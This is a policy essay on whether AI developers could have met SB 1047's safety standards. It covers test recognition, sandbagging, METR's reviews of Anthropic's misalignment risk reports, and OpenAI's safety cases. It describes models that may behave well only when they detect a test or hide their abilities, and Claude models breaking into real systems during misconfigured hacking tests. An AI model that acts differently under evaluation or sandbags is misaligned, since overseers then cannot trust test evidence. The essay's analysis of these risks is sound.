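The testing rules in SB 1047 mentioned fine-tuning and later modification, but not the possibility that a model might act differently when it recognizes a test. Such a model might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly at a task to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose testers watch 100 runs and see no misbehavior. If the model never recognizes a test, they can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, the same result is compatible with misbehavior in nearly 30% of real situations. A thousand clean runs would lower that limit to about 3%, but testers would have to know the recognition rate to calculate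 it, and more runs won't help if the model recognizes every test.

Developers don't know that rate with any confidence. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested. In principle, testers could separate the two explanations by running the same model in increasingly realistic settings and checking whether its behavior got worse as the signs of a test disappeared. But the most realistic setting is the real world, where a failed test could hurt people.

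METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage was also about this problem. In its March review, METR (2026) thought awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model was well behaved. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, raises a related worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026): it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on the published measures of good behavior.

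A model that thinks it is being tested can also appear more dangerous than it is. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The incidents are alarming because the systems were real, but they may overstate how willing the models would be to attack systems they knew were real, since a model has less reason to leave a target alone if it believes the target is fake.

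Anthropic also had trouble finding all the cases. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. SB 1047 would have relied on developers to know what had happened in their own tests, but Anthropic needed two attempts to find these incidents even though it was looking carefully.

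For the biology experiment, test recognition is probably a smaller problem than elicitation. Developers can fine-tune a model on a task and reward it for succeeding, which makes it harder for the model to hold back, and the experiment measures what the volunteers manage to do with its help. Test recognition most weakens tests of what a model would choose to do on its own, which matter for SB 1047's category of autonomous crime and for loss of control.

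### Arguing from weakness and arguing from safeguards

A developer that wants to show that its model won't cause a catastrophe can argue that the model is too weak to do so, or that its safeguards are good enough. SB 1047's original safety determination was based only on the first argument. The bill's test included risk from June 2024, so developers could then use the second argument as well.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on a model's limited capabilities below the High threshold and on safeguards above it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

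The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous is easier to rely on than the argument that its safeguards will hold, because it doesn't depend on how clever attackers are or whether a filter works. But with each stronger model, the gap between the abilities testers observe and those that would be dangerous shrinks, until it is no larger than the uncertainty about how much ability the tests failed to bring out. After that, a company can't rule out the danger, even if the model is harmless.

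Anthropic added biological-weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December, OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and planning layers of safeguards accordingly. Dario Amodei gave a more direct reason for Anthropic's biological safeguards in October 2026, when he told Nathan Calvin that the company had seen "concerning results" in experiments on how much its models help people with biology (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

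OpenAI has gone from being unable to rule out a hazardous hacking capability in its models to reporting one. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says Astra is the first OpenAI model to meet the framework's Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because no developer could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in such a model, the case for releasing it has to depend on safeguards.

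Tests of safeguards face a version of the elicitation problem. Getting past a filter proves that it is weak, but a tester who fails may have missed a method that works. Amodei also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This is good evidence that the safeguards have some effect, but a company can't count the attempts it doesn't notice.

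One advantage of safeguards is that a company can repair them. If someone breaks a filter on a hosted model, the company can fix it the same day and ban the user. A company that has published a model's weights can do neither, so nearly the only argument it can make for the model's safety is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. That argument is becoming harder to make as models grow more capable.

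### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed arguments a company has made for the safety of its models. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including some it had not released. The section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025.

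Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behavior and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behavior. It says that some of these kinds of evidence, taken individually, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

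Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a flaw, and models' ability to recognize tests could be such a flaw. If models behave well because they know they are being tested, both the record of earlier models and the tests of the new ones look better than they should. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes and may be hiding more ability than it thinks.

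Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

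An example with invented numbers shows why METR's reason matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and a 60% chance that safeguards would stop it from doing catastrophic harm. That leaves a 2% risk, which is far too high for a catastrophe. If the model is also so limited that it would succeed only one time in a hundred, the risk falls to 0.02%. If it could succeed half the time and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1%, fifty times higher. An argument that depends on a model being weak can therefore stop holding when a more capable model is released.

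METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The review shows that one well-informed outsider was unconvinced by the report's evidence, though it may have been possible to get better evidence.

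METR had far more access for its next assessment, on AI's contribution to Anthropic's research, but its conclusions were still mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

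Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors speed up their work. This concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question where, by METR's own account, much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

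Cotra argues that the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure the risk. She would rather have outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with them. Her argument is strongest for loss of control and weaker for the simpler question of whether a company ran the tests it promised, which an auditor could answer today.

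### OpenAI adopts safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's process as including safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before release.

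Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organized argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the hacking example might begin with the claim that criminals won't be able to use the model to shut down a hospital network. It would then give supporting claims, for instance that the filters block intrusion requests and that staff would notice an attack in progress, with evidence for each. A critic can then identify the exact step that fails, which is much harder with only a set of test results and a conclusion.

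*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published the month after the veto of SB 1047, said developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. This standard is close to the reasonable assurance that the bill required in the summer of 2024. But the bill offered no method for meeting its standard, and legislators could not have pointed to a company that had one.

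OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Testing is also harder because an AI model, unlike an aircraft wing, may recognize that it is being tested.

Applying safety cases to training runs also helps answer the old objection that nobody can assess a model before it exists. OpenAI's proposal concerns whether to continue a run, so the developer can update its safety case as the model develops.

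Someone still has to reject a safety case when it is bad. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and when assessors may publish. These are better conditions than METR had for its October review of Anthropic. But OpenAI chose the assessors and can end the program, and no law requires it to act on their findings.

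### Which standards a developer could have met

For biological weapons, the leading companies would have had a few months at most in which they could honestly meet the duty to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. Epoch AI estimates that the first public model above the bill's compute threshold appeared in February 2025. By May, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was confident that its models were too weak to help with biological weapons. The window is a rough estimate because both companies were applying their own thresholds for danger, while the bill's was mass casualties.

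Developers could have ruled out a cyberattack capability for longer, perhaps until late 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI had effectively concluded that it could not. They could probably have ruled out a nuclear capability for longest, because the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Companies well behind the frontier could have met the standard for several more years, provided they were not also too far behind at eliciting their models' capabilities. For developers that published weights, even the early determinations would have been uncertain, because they had to account for later modifications to the model.

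Under SB 1047, a developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability would only have had to meet the full set of duties. Opus 4 and Astra were in roughly that position under their companies' own frameworks. But the developer's protocol still had to name tests sufficient to rule out the danger, and by 2026 nobody could honestly have named such tests for hacking.

Reasonable assurance was an easier standard to meet because a developer could rely on its safeguards. A careful company could probably have met it for misuse of a hosted model throughout 2024 and 2025, at first because its models were weak and later because it screened requests and monitored its users. In 2026 it is a close call and depends on how well those safeguards withstand determined attackers. A company that published the weights of a model with Astra's abilities could not have met the standard.

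METR's October review is the best available evidence on misalignment, and it suggests that Anthropic would have fallen short of the standard, which calls for high confidence. METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably true but the argument for it inadequate. A court applying the July 2024 text would have had to find that Anthropic failed to meet the standard, even though the models were very likely safe enough.

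A developer could have met the standard of reasonable care at any time and for any of these risks, because the standard depends on what the developer does and on what anyone could have known. In 2024 that might have meant a decent set of tests with the safeguards off, some fine-tuning and a biology study with more than 40 volunteers. By late 2026 it would have meant considerably more. After the AISI runs and the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that connected a hacking test to the internet without close supervision would now have great difficulty showing that it had been careful. If OpenAI's safety cases and embedded assessors work, they will raise expectations further, because the enrolled bill told courts to compare a developer with its peers.

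Companies would have found it harder to be confident that they were complying with the enrolled bill's separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Careful testing would have given a company a good defense, but it could not yet have shown whether a model's risk of loss of control was unreasonable.
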